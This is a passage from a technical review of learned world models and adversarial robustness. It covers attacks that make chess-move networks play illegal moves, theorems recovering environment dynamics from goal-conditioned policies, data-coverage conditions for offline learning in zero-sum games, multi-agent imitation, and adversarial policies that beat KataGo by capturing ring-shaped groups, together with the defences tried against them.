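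Legality rates are averages over the positions in the test. Balogh and Jelasity used a stricter standard, calling a network *sound* if its chosen continuation is legal after every possible sequence of legal moves. A single counterexample disproves soundness, so they built opponents that look for one.

The 24 networks had 86 million parameters each, and each was trained on a different combination of one of six datasets and one of four objectives. Three datasets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by Stockfish against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. The first objective was next-token prediction, and the second was to give every legal move equal probability. The other two objectives each added to one of these the task of reporting the position of every piece.

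The networks received only the moves, so they had to keep track of the board. Those trained on the largest random dataset, the Stockfish games or the Lichess games chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on unseen games of the same type. None of them was sound, because each still chose some illegal moves.

In each attack, the opponent played White and made only legal moves, while the network answered with its most probable move. The strongest attack tried every legal move for White and chose the one that led the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. An attack succeeded if the network eventually broke a rule, including by declaring the game over when it wasn't.

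Each trial began with an opening from the network's own training data. Balogh and Jelasity then repeated the test with random opening moves that were legal but absent from the data. These are the success rates against the next-token network that trained on the Lichess games:

| Opponent | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 11% | 24% | 36% | 50% |
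| Search for illegal replies | 39% | 67% | 79% | 86% |

On ordinary test games, 99.85% of this network's moves were legal. If its errors were independent, it would make an illegal move in about 6% of games in which it played 40 moves. The search led it to make an illegal move in 39% of games, even from familiar openings, because the search could steer towards positions where errors were likely. After 60 random moves, an opponent that wasn't trying to cause errors led to illegal moves in a larger share of games than the search had from familiar openings.

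### Random games and good games compared again

The next-token network trained on 10 million random games had a legality rate of 99.86%, almost the same as the Lichess network's, yet the strongest attack succeeded in 97% of its games. Even an opponent playing at random caused an error in 67%. This complicates the earlier view that random data produce a better implicit model.

The gap between the 97% and 39% failure rates exaggerates how much the two networks differ in their knowledge of how the pieces move. In about half of its failures, the random-game network wrongly predicted that the game had ended. The attack forced it to make an illegal move in 45% of its games. The Lichess network's rate of illegal moves can be at most 39%, its total failure rate. However, wrongly predicting the end of the game also stops the trial, so some of the games that stopped this way might have produced an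 illegal move later.

The way the network picks its move probably matters too. After training on random games, about 30 legal moves may each have a probability near 3%, so an illegal move needs only slightly more than that to rank first. After training on good games, the preferred move might have a probability of 50%, which an illegal move is much less likely to exceed. A network can therefore be less accurate about the full set of legal moves and still make fewer illegal ones. Balogh and Jelasity compared the moves to which each network gave at least 1% probability with the legal moves, and found a closer match in the networks trained on random games.

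Good play can also hide gaps by keeping games short. Against a random opponent, the next-token Lichess network's games lasted about 50 moves after the opening on average, compared with about 132 for the network trained on the same games with equal targets. The next-token network may often have won by checkmate before it made an error. Many networks with equal targets became suddenly unreliable when games exceeded 150 moves, the longest in their training data. The random opponent eventually caused an error in 91% of the equal-target network's games and 11% of the next-token network's, but much of that difference may reflect game length.

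These results are consistent with the general argument for exploratory data. They show that a test of the most probable move measures the policy and the implicit model together, and that a strong policy can prevent a weak model from causing failures. Random openings reduce this protection, and the Lichess network's failure rate then rises towards that of the random-game network.

### When the network has the board but does not use it

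Balogh and Jelasity also tried an attack that made a probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. It was one of the weaker attacks. In 81% of the cases where it induced an illegal move from the Lichess next-token network, the move was also illegal on the board that the probe read from the network.

Training the network to report the board state made little difference to how often attacks succeeded. For the Lichess games, the probe's accuracy rose from 97% to almost 100%, but the strongest attack still succeeded in about 35% of games from familiar openings. A network can therefore contain an accurate description of the state without using it to choose an action.

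Beckmann and colleagues established that the taxi network used its internal map by editing that map. Balogh and Jelasity have less direct evidence about what causes a chess move. Their probes read only the last layer, where changes that would improve the reported board were almost unrelated to changes that would improve the predicted move. This is consistent with separate mechanisms for reporting the board and predicting the move, but both could still depend on the same representation of the board in an earlier layer.

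### Does a network trained to win keep the whole game?

The Othello results also started a dispute about networks trained to win. One participant suggested training a network on legal moves first, freezing it, and then adding layers that learn to play well. The final network would contain a good implicit model that researchers could inspect. The objection was that the new layers might ignore the frozen ones if simpler shortcuts worked as well.

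The critics went further and argued that, with enough training, a network that maximises reward keeps information only about the parts of the world that affect reward. If Othello had a button that won the game on the first move, the best policy would be to press it, which requires no knowledge of Othello. Chess endgame databases are a real example. They allow perfect play in positions with few pieces, but they contain nothing like a concept of chess, because they don't include whatever model was needed to compute them.

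The other side replied that real training stops long before this limit. Many networks can also produce the same optimal behaviour, some with a model and some without, so an argument about optimal behaviour cannot show which kind will result from training. The critics accepted that large general-purpose networks would probably retain much of what they had learned. They expected the loss mainly in small, fast networks that engineers train to imitate larger ones for a particular job.

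They also thought forgetting would be easy to prevent by adding a description of the state to the training objective. Balogh and Jelasity's experiment only partly supports this, because the board became easier to read but the moves became barely more reliable.

The button example assumes a single goal. If someone can also ask the agent to reach any given arrangement of discs, pressing the button is no longer enough. How much of the world a policy must encode therefore depends on how many different things it must be able to do.

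### Recovering a model from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a theorem in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent takes goals as input and can achieve a wide enough range of them, anyone who can query its policy can work out the environment's transition probabilities from its choices.

Suppose the robot's move north from (5, 5) succeeds with an unknown probability. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can go east first and then succeed in at most k of 50 attempts at the move, or go west first and then succeed in more than k of the 50. Only attempts at this move from this cell count, so the robot must not influence the outcome by trying something else.

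If the true probability is 0.95, the second option is more likely to succeed for every k up to 47, and the first for every k from 48. A competent robot therefore switches its first move from west to east between 47 and 48, and dividing the midpoint, 47.5, by 50 gives 0.95. In this example, even a robot whose success rate may be up to 10% below the best possible has to switch at the same point. The policy's first move for each goal is enough to work out the probability, so nobody needs to run the 50 attempts.

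The theorem applies this procedure to every transition. It assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the dynamics do not change. The agent must see the full state and choose its actions without randomness. Let n be the largest number of consecutive subgoals in a goal, and let δ be the agent's largest allowed shortfall, as a fraction of the best possible success rate. The recovered probability P̂ then differs from the true one, P, by at most

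$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each attempt uses two subgoals and the first move adds one, so the 50 attempts correspond to n = 101. With δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.03. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step need not encode a model. Its choices can be optimal even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from them.

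In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, agents were trained on random behaviour, and the dynamics were recovered from their choices. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem applies only to agents that take a goal as input, so it does not settle the dispute about networks trained to win. A chess network that always plays to win takes no such input. Richens and colleagues also note that their result shows the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

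The theorem also does not show that any particular policy will generalise. It assumes competence on goals involving every state and action, including those the training data never covered. If the robot has learned only the expert's route, we have no reason to think it meets this condition. The theorem is more useful in reverse, because it implies that a policy that does not encode the dynamics of some region cannot be reliably competent at long goals there.

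The bound is also weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the bound for n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, five times the probability. The agent may therefore have learned almost nothing about an unlikely fall down the stairs. Richens and colleagues suggest that recovered models could help people check the safety of capable agents, but such checks may need far greater accuracy. Earlier, a guarantee over runs of 100 steps required an error of roughly 0.01%. Reaching that under this bound would take goals with about 11 million subgoals, even for the move that succeeds 95% of the time.

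### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose their actions partly at random, provided δ is below one half. These agents still need a world model, but the recovered model is less precise. For the robot's 50 attempts, the bound on the error rises from about 0.03 to 0.07. The paper also shows that simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between only two sequences of subgoals, and that the error can then shrink almost in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

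The original theorem requires the agent to do well on every goal. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only a small average shortfall across a family of goals, and also allows random choices. This is closer to how people evaluate real systems, but the guarantee then covers only the average error of the recovered model, which may still be badly wrong about particular transitions.

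When an agent sees only part of the state, different hidden dynamics can produce identical observations, so its choices cannot always reveal the true transition probabilities. Nayebi instead proves that if two histories end in the same observation but require opposite, confident predictions, an agent whose memory does not distinguish them must do badly on at least one.

For example, the robot whose sensors report only adjacent walls gets identical readings at (3, 5) and (8, 5), but two moves west bring it to a wall only from (3, 5). If both starting cells are equally common, it will wrongly predict whether it will meet a wall half the time unless it remembers how it reached its current cell. A chess network that reads only moves also needs memory, because the latest move does not determine where the other pieces are.

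## Why an opponent makes the gap larger

An opponent tries to make the agent fail, which nobody was doing in most of the experiments so far. Its moves partly determine which situations the agent meets, so it can create rare ones on purpose, as the search for illegal replies did with chess networks.

### From average errors to worst cases

Suppose a game-playing program faces 200 positions in each game, and each position in ordinary play has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being one that it badly misplays. An ordinary game then contains such a position with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)²⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. A tester who runs the program on 1,000 ordinary games has an 82% chance of never seeing the mistake.

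An opponent who knows one of these positions and can steer play there will reach it in almost every game. The policy and its error rate of one in a million on ordinary positions are unchanged, but positions of this kind now make up one in 200 of those the program faces, a 5,000-fold increase. If the mistake loses the game, the program goes from losing one game in 5,000 this way to losing nearly all of them.

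In symbols, let μ be the program's policy, ν the opponent's, and ℓ(s) the cost of the program's mistake in state s. The visitation distribution now depends on both policies, so it becomes d^{μ,ν}. Tests against ordinary opponents ν₀ estimate the left-hand side of

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\mu,\nu_0}}[\ell(s)]\;\le\;\max_{\nu}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\mu,\nu}}[\ell(s)]$$

but performance against a determined opponent depends on the right-hand side. The standard guarantee of supervised learning bounds only the left.

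The opponent still has to find the weakness and reach it. Finding it by chance would take about 5,000 ordinary games, though an opponent with a copy of the program can search more cleverly. Reaching it also depends on the program's own moves, which may lead elsewhere. (A planner seeks out errors in its own model too, but those errors make a plan look better than it is, whereas an opponent looks for errors that lose the game.)

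### Familiar rules, unfamiliar positions

With two players, the probability of a trajectory has one more factor than before:

$$p(\tau)=d_0(s_0)\prod_t \mu(a_t\mid s_t)\,\nu(b_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,b_t)$$

Here b is the opponent's action, and T now contains the rules of the game. A new opponent changes ν but not T. Everything a model has correctly learned about the rules therefore stays correct, but the states the policy encounters can change completely.

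Suppose a second robot enters the 10-by-10 grid and tries to block the first. If the two cannot share a cell, there are 9,900 possible states. In training, the second robot always stayed in the eastern half, so at least 4,950 of these states never occurred. A new opponent that uses the western half can produce all of them. The first robot's policy was not trained on any of these states, and the best move in each depends on where both robots are.

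The model has much less to learn because, apart from collisions, each robot's next cell depends only on its own cell and move. If the same rules apply to both robots, data on the 400 pairs of cell and move are enough to predict either one, wherever the opponent goes. A planner could use this model to compare the opponent's possible replies in a state that never occurred in training. However, if the planner looks only a few moves ahead and then relies on a learned value function, the opponent can also steer play into states outside that function's training data.

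This advantage depends on the model having learned the rules in a form that carries over, which the chess networks had not fully done.

### When the model is exposed too

Many models do not take the opponent's action as an input. They treat the opponent as part of the environment and predict the state at the agent's next turn, so they actually learn

$$T_\nu(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \nu(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

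which changes whenever the opponent's policy does. Suppose that in some state the second robot went north nine times in ten during training and east the rest of the time. If a new opponent reverses these frequencies, the model puts 80% of the probability on the wrong next states. As with the worn motor, the input is familiar but the prediction is out of date.

A planner can avoid this problem by using only a model of the rules and assuming that the opponent will always make its most damaging reply, so that it does not need to predict the opponent. This makes the planner cautious. It will reject a plan that works against every likely reply but fails against an unlikely one.

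An opponent may also be able to alter the sensor readings, for example by painting a doorway on a wall. If the policy and the model use the same camera, the painted doorway can mislead both. The model then has no advantage over the policy, because having learned how robots move does not help it detect a fake doorway.

In *How Hard is it to Confuse a World Model?*, Radji and Maillard (2025) studied how little a model's learned dynamics, rather than its inputs, would have to change before a worse policy looked better than the best one. Their model had learned a small U-shaped maze from 50,000 random transitions. The best policy went round a wall, and the worse one was designed for a maze with that wall moved. An optimiser adjusted the model's predictions of movement until the worse policy scored higher, while keeping the altered model statistically close to the original on runs of the best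 policy. An agent that only ever followed the best policy would therefore have little evidence to tell the two models apart.

Better-trained models were harder to confuse. The optimiser first succeeded after 165 steps with a model trained for 100 passes through the data, and after 1,506 steps with one trained for 500. Even in the best-trained model, the necessary changes were concentrated at the walls, which the altered model let the agent pass through, and most of the maze stayed the same. The experiment used one small maze and one type of network, and the number of optimiser steps is only an indirect measure of resistance. But if the pattern is general, an attacker who could tamper with a model's inputs would only need to make the model wrong about one wall.

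Tampering can also happen before training. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) considers an adversary who replaces a fraction ε of the recorded transitions. It proves that any learner can then fall short by on the order of Hdε, where H is the number of steps in a game and d is the number of features that describe a state and a pair of actions. Collecting more data does not remove this shortfall if the adversary can corrupt the same fraction of it.

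### Two games that the data cannot distinguish

Even with honest data, learning to play against an opponent requires broader coverage than learning to act alone. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) worked out how much broader. In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the first player tries to maximise a reward and the second tries to minimise the same reward. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies (μ*, ν*) where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

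Let V^{μ,ν} be the expected total reward when the players use μ and ν. The distance of a pair of strategies from equilibrium is its *duality gap*:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\mu,\nu)=\max_{\mu'}V^{\mu',\nu}-\min_{\nu'}V^{\mu,\nu'}$$

This is the most any first player could get against ν, minus the least μ can get against any opponent. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

For a single agent with a fixed dataset, it is enough for the data to cover one good policy. The natural counterpart would be data covering one equilibrium, but Cui and Du show with two tiny games that this is not enough. Each game lasts one move. The first player picks a row, the second picks a column at the same time, and the cell gives the reward:

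| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

A cell is an equilibrium if it is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row, since then neither player can gain by switching alone. The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) in game 1 and (a₂, b₂) in game 2.

Suppose the dataset contains any number of plays of the three cells the games share, but none of (a₂, b₁). It covers the equilibrium of each game but does not show which game produced it. A learner that settles on (a₁, b₁) has a gap of 0 in game 1 and 0.75 in game 2. One that settles on (a₂, b₂) has a gap of 0.75 in game 1. If both players choose each action with equal probability, the gap is 0.25 in both games, and Cui and Du prove that no method can guarantee a smaller one.

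The pessimism that works for a single agent fails here because the two players have opposite worst cases. The first player assumes that the missing reward is 0 and plays a₁, while the second assumes that it is 1 and plays b₂. In either game, one player's assumption is wrong, and that player gives up 0.5.

The data must also show what happens when one player leaves the equilibrium, so Cui and Du require it to cover μ* against every strategy of the second player, and ν* against every strategy of the first. They call this *unilateral concentration*, and later papers often call it unilateral coverage. In a one-move game whose equilibrium is a single cell, it means covering that cell's row and column. With ten actions per player, that is 19 of the 100 cells. The other 81 are not needed, because a cell's row and column are enough to prove that it is an equilibrium.

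Both small games lack just one cell of this cross. Cui and Du conclude that no weaker coverage condition is enough for every game. The same example works when the players move in turn.

### The amount of data

A coefficient C* measures how well a dataset covers these deviations. It is the two-player version of the coverage coefficient:

$$C^*=\max_{h,\,x}\;\frac{\max\big\{\max_{\nu}d_h^{\mu^*,\nu}(x),\;\max_{\mu}d_h^{\mu,\nu^*}(x)\big\}}{D_h(x)}$$

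Here x is a state together with an action for each player. The numerator is the highest probability x can have at step h while one player keeps to the equilibrium, and D_h(x) is the probability of x in the data. If there are several equilibria, C* is the smallest of their coefficients. C* is infinite for the dataset above because (a₂, b₁) never occurs. If the data were spread evenly over the three cells of game 1's cross, C* would be 3.

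With n recorded games, Cui and Du's algorithm finds a pair of strategies whose gap is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*SABH^3}{n}}$$

where S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players, and H is the number of steps. Halving the gap takes four times as much data, and doubling the length of the game takes eight times as much. The bound applies once n reaches about C*SABH⁴. If the players move in turn, as in chess, the factor AB disappears, because such games always have an equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

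The algorithm works backwards from the last step and keeps two estimates of every value, one for each player. It subtracts a penalty from the first player's estimate and adds a penalty to the second player's. These penalties shrink as the data on a state and pair of actions grow. At each state, the algorithm solves the resulting small matrix game once for each player.

The proof shows why the data must cover one player's equilibrium strategy, μ*, against every opponent. The first player's loss is at most twice the total penalty when μ* plays against a particular opposing strategy. The algorithm computes that opposing strategy, so nobody can know it when collecting the data. Only data on μ* against all opponents can ensure that the penalties along the path of play are small.

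A learned model can achieve the best possible rate. The algorithm by Yan and colleagues counts the recorded transitions to estimate the probability of each next state, which gives a complete model of the game, and then plans pessimistically for each player in that model. To bring each player's shortfall down to ε, it needs about

$$\frac{C^*_{\text{clipped}}\,S(A+B)}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

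transitions, where γ is the discount factor and C*_clipped is a version of C* that is never larger. The number of actions enters as a sum instead of a product. With 100 actions per player, that replaces a factor of 10,000 with one of 200. Yan and colleagues also prove that no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

Their model is a table, so data on one state and pair of actions give no information about any other. It therefore needs unilateral coverage, even though it is a model. The model of the two robots does not need this coverage for movement, because it predicts unrecorded combinations from local rules. In the two small games, a program with the rules built in could look up the reward for (a₂, b₁) without any data.

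### When thinner coverage is enough

Unilateral coverage is necessary in the worst case, but many games require less coverage. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) shows this with an algorithm that estimates the gap directly. For each candidate strategy pair, the algorithm calculates the highest value a player might obtain by deviating, consistent with the data, and subtracts the lowest value the player might obtain by not deviating. It returns the pair with the smallest difference.

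Their example is a one-move game with three actions per player:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| a₂ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

If the row player maximises, the equilibrium is (a₁, b₁). (The paper's text gives the players the opposite aims, but then this cell would not be an equilibrium.) Suppose the data contain the equilibrium cell with probability p₁ and each of the other four cells in its row and column with a much smaller probability p₂. A guarantee based on unilateral coverage needs about 1/(p₂ε²) samples for a gap of ε, because it requires a precise estimate of every deviation.

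A few samples of (a₁, b₂) are enough to show that the column player would do worse there, whether the reward is 0.75 or 0.7. Once the data have ruled out all four deviations, only the equilibrium cell needs a precise estimate, so the number of samples needed falls to the larger of 1/p₂ and 1/(p₁ε²), ignoring constants and logarithms. With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, it drops from 10 million to 20,000. The deviations still have to appear in the data, but they can be rare if they are clearly bad.

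Two papers also object that unilateral coverage is defined in terms of the equilibrium, which the learner is trying to find. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) therefore considers the condition circular and uses one based on a reference policy instead. *Fast Rates in $\alpha$-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) adds that games that are not zero-sum can have several equilibria, and that finding even one may be intractable. It calls the condition "practically unverifiable" in such games.

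The objection is right that nobody can check the condition before learning. This matters less after learning in zero-sum games, because Cui and Du's algorithm does not need to know C* and bounds its own error. The difference between its two estimates of the game's value is, with high probability, an upper bound on the gap. For the dataset with the missing cell, the estimates settle at 0.25 and 0.75 however much data arrives, so the user can see from the difference of 0.5 that the data are insufficient. The estimated gap that Zhang, Bai and Jiang minimise can be used in a similar way if their class of value functions is rich enough.

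Other recent work applies the unilateral coverage condition in new settings. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses it for agents that learn from human preferences, some of which may be corrupted. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) extends it to games in which some information is private, where the data need only cover deviations within a restricted class of feasible policies. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) removes the pessimistic penalty in games that lower players' payoffs for straying from a reference policy, but still assumes unilateral coverage.

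With many players, the condition requires far less data than covering every joint action. Five players with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but only 46 of them differ from a given equilibrium in at most one player's action, assuming nobody randomises in that equilibrium.

### Imitating experts when others can deviate

Recordings of expert play are a poor source of data on deviations, because experts who keep to an equilibrium do not deviate. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for a learner that imitates a coordinator. Its example is a navigation app that recommends routes to many drivers and learns from an earlier version of itself, which serves as the expert.

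If every driver obeys, imitation works much as it does for a single agent. Tang and colleagues define the *value gap* as the most that any driver loses compared with the expert's recommendations. The quadratic bound for cloning still holds, with ε as the error rate on the expert's states. Methods that also run the learned policy and match its behaviour to the expert's can reduce the gap to the order of εH.

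But drivers can ignore the app. Let J_i(σ) be driver i's expected total reward when everyone follows the recommendations σ, and J_i(σ, φ_i) the reward when driver i alone deviates according to a rule φ_i. The app's *regret* is the largest gain that any driver can make by deviating:

$$\mathcal R(\sigma)=\max_i\max_{\phi_i}\big[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

The *regret gap* is the learned app's regret minus the expert's. Tang and colleagues prove that it can grow in proportion to H even when every situation and every combination of actions occurs exactly as often under the learned app as under the expert.

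Suppose the expert sends everyone along a ring road, which takes 30 minutes. If one driver cut through a village, the expert would send other traffic the same way and the shortcut would take 40 minutes, so no driver has a reason to try it and the recordings never include one in the village. A learned app may copy the expert perfectly on the ring road but fail to send other traffic through the village when a driver turns off. The shortcut then takes 15 minutes, and every driver has a reason to take it. More recordings of obedient drivers would not show how the expert responds when someone turns off.

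Running the learned policy can reduce the damage from compounding errors for a single agent, but it would not be enough for the app. It would show what happens after a driver enters the village, but not what the expert would have recommended next. A perfect model of traffic would not show the expert's recommendation either. The app could use the model to calculate good recommendations of its own if the drivers' preferences were known, but in this problem they are not.

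Tang and colleagues give guarantees under two alternative assumptions, one of which is that the expert's runs visit every state with a frequency of at least β. Cloning then has a regret gap of at most the order of εuH/β, where u is an upper limit on the reward lost through a single deviation. With 1,000 states, β cannot exceed 0.001, so the bound is at least 1,000 times εuH. If ε = 0.001, u = 2 and H = 100, the bound is at least 200, which is the largest possible difference in total reward when each step earns between −1 and 1. Their algorithm MALICE removes the factor 1/β by giving more weight to recorded states that deviations would make common.

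The other assumption is that the expert can answer questions during training. BLADES, a multi-agent version of DAgger, simulates deviations, asks the expert what it would recommend in the resulting states, and trains on the answers. It achieves the same εuH without requiring the recordings to cover every state.

Both algorithms go through every possible deviation in every round. For one agent with 100 states and four actions, a deviation assigns an action to each of the 400 combinations of state and recommendation, so there are 4⁴⁰⁰ possible deviations, which is more than 10²⁴⁰. Tang and colleagues describe the algorithms as idealised and leave practical versions to future work. An engineer would have to choose a small set of plausible deviations, and the guarantee would cover only those.

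For two-player zero-sum games, *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) shows that it is enough for the recordings to cover the best responses to each expert's strategy, rather than every state. Recordings of expert play may not meet this condition, because an opponent may have several equally good replies and the recorded expert may always have chosen the same one. Another reply would be just as good against the expert but would lead to positions for which the imitator has no example. The paper constructs a game in which no method that learns only from recordings can find an equilibrium, even with unlimited data.

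## Go programs: exact rules and a learned policy that can be beaten

Programmers can write out the rules of Go completely, so a Go program doesn't have to learn what each move does. If it loses, the cause is its learned judgement or the limits of its search. KataGo, a free program far stronger than any human, is the best-studied case because researchers have trained opponents specifically to beat it.

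Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called *eyes*, is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

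### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and returns two main outputs. The policy gives each possible next move a probability, and the value function estimates each player's chance of winning. KataGo's creator explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program plays better than its network alone because it also reads ahead.

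It does this by *Monte Carlo tree search*. The search starts from the current position and follows a path of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The value function scores that position, and the search averages the score into every move along the path. Each such pass is a *visit*. In simplified form, the path always continues with the move that has the highest

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

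Here Q is the move's average score so far for the player whose turn it is, P is the policy's probability for the move, N counts visits, and c is a constant. A move with a low P gets few visits unless its early scores are good. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the most visited move.

KataGo uses the exact rules of Go to compute the position after each move, so its model of the game has no error. But P and the scores behind Q are learned. KataGo learns them by playing itself, training the policy to reproduce the choices of the search and the value function to predict who won. Most of the training positions are therefore ones that arise when both players play like KataGo.

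### An adversary trained against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the *adversary*, only to beat KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. In its search, it used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's policy to predict the replies. It started from random weights and learned only from its own turns in games against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved.

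The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass while behind under the scoring rules used in its training. The researchers added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so the researchers repeated the training and got a second adversary with a completely different strategy.

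This second adversary also beat KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the difference between them may be due to chance. However, the researchers saw the same downward trend in other tests.

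The adversary loses to amateur Go players. Training it to find KataGo's weakness took a lot of computation, about 14% as much as training KataGo itself. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness.

### Rings of stones

The adversary tries to get KataGo to build a large group that forms a closed ring around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then fills the ring's liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo's value function estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

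Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against such programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, since its search predicted KataGo's moves rather than its actual opponent's. Wang and colleagues cite Timbers and others, who used a similar method to beat a replica of AlphaZero, the program whose design KataGo extends, in 65% of games at 800 visits.

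People can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone, and he beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since repeated the attack against several programs, so it does not depend on one memorised sequence of moves.

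### Why exact rules did not rescue the search

Every position in KataGo's search follows from the rules, including the one in which the ring is captured. With unlimited visits, the search would find that position and the moves that prevent it. But if each player has 200 legal moves at every turn, there are 8 million sequences of three moves and 1.6 billion of four, so even ten million visits cannot cover every four-move sequence. The search therefore relies on the policy to choose which sequences to follow and on the value function to score the positions where they stop.

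The policy and the value function can both be wrong about a ring. Suppose the capture is six moves away and the policy gives each of the necessary moves a probability of 10%. If visits followed these probabilities, about ten visits in ten million would reach the capture. The rest would end earlier, at positions where the ring is still on the board and the value function scores it as safe. The ten correct scores would hardly change the average. The search also uses KataGo's own network to choose the opponent's replies, so it rarely examines an attack that the network rates as hopeless.

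The search gives a reply more visits once its scores improve, so the adversary wins less often as KataGo searches more. But the improvement is slow. KataGo still loses most games when its visits rise from 4,096 to ten million, which is about 2,400 times as much work. A more efficient search would help in the same limited way. According to KataGo's *Releases*, the program now examines a position only once when different move orders lead to it, but this does not change how the value function scores that position.

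Search helps much more with mistakes whose consequences come quickly. The adversary that relied on early passing won 15% of its games against KataGo at only eight visits when it used the search it had trained with. It won 88% when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, which took much more computation.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the latest network at 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, though the second figure comes from only 40 games.

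*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later KataGo networks and also tested two other defences. The second defence trained KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

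The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable mostly use *convolutional* networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a *vision transformer*, in which any part of the board can exchange information with any other in a single layer. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits, it plays at the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

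| Defence | Win rate of earlier adversaries | Win rate of a retrained adversary at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-constructed positions (May 2024 network) | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (at 512 visits) | 78% |

The middle column makes the defences look better than they are. The 2.5% for the vision transformer is not evidence of a defence, because the earlier adversary had never trained against the vision transformer and did about as badly against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

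All three retrained adversaries in the table still captured rings. They differed in details such as the ring's size and the shape of the group inside it, which make little difference to a human defender. KataGo learned to handle the versions it met in training, and usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest, but this ability did not reliably carry over to the next version.

The nine-round defence did make attacks harder when the program used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the defended program's total computation. It won 81% of games against the program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The ninth-round adversary, which won 42% at 65,536 visits, had used 26% as much computation as the defended program.

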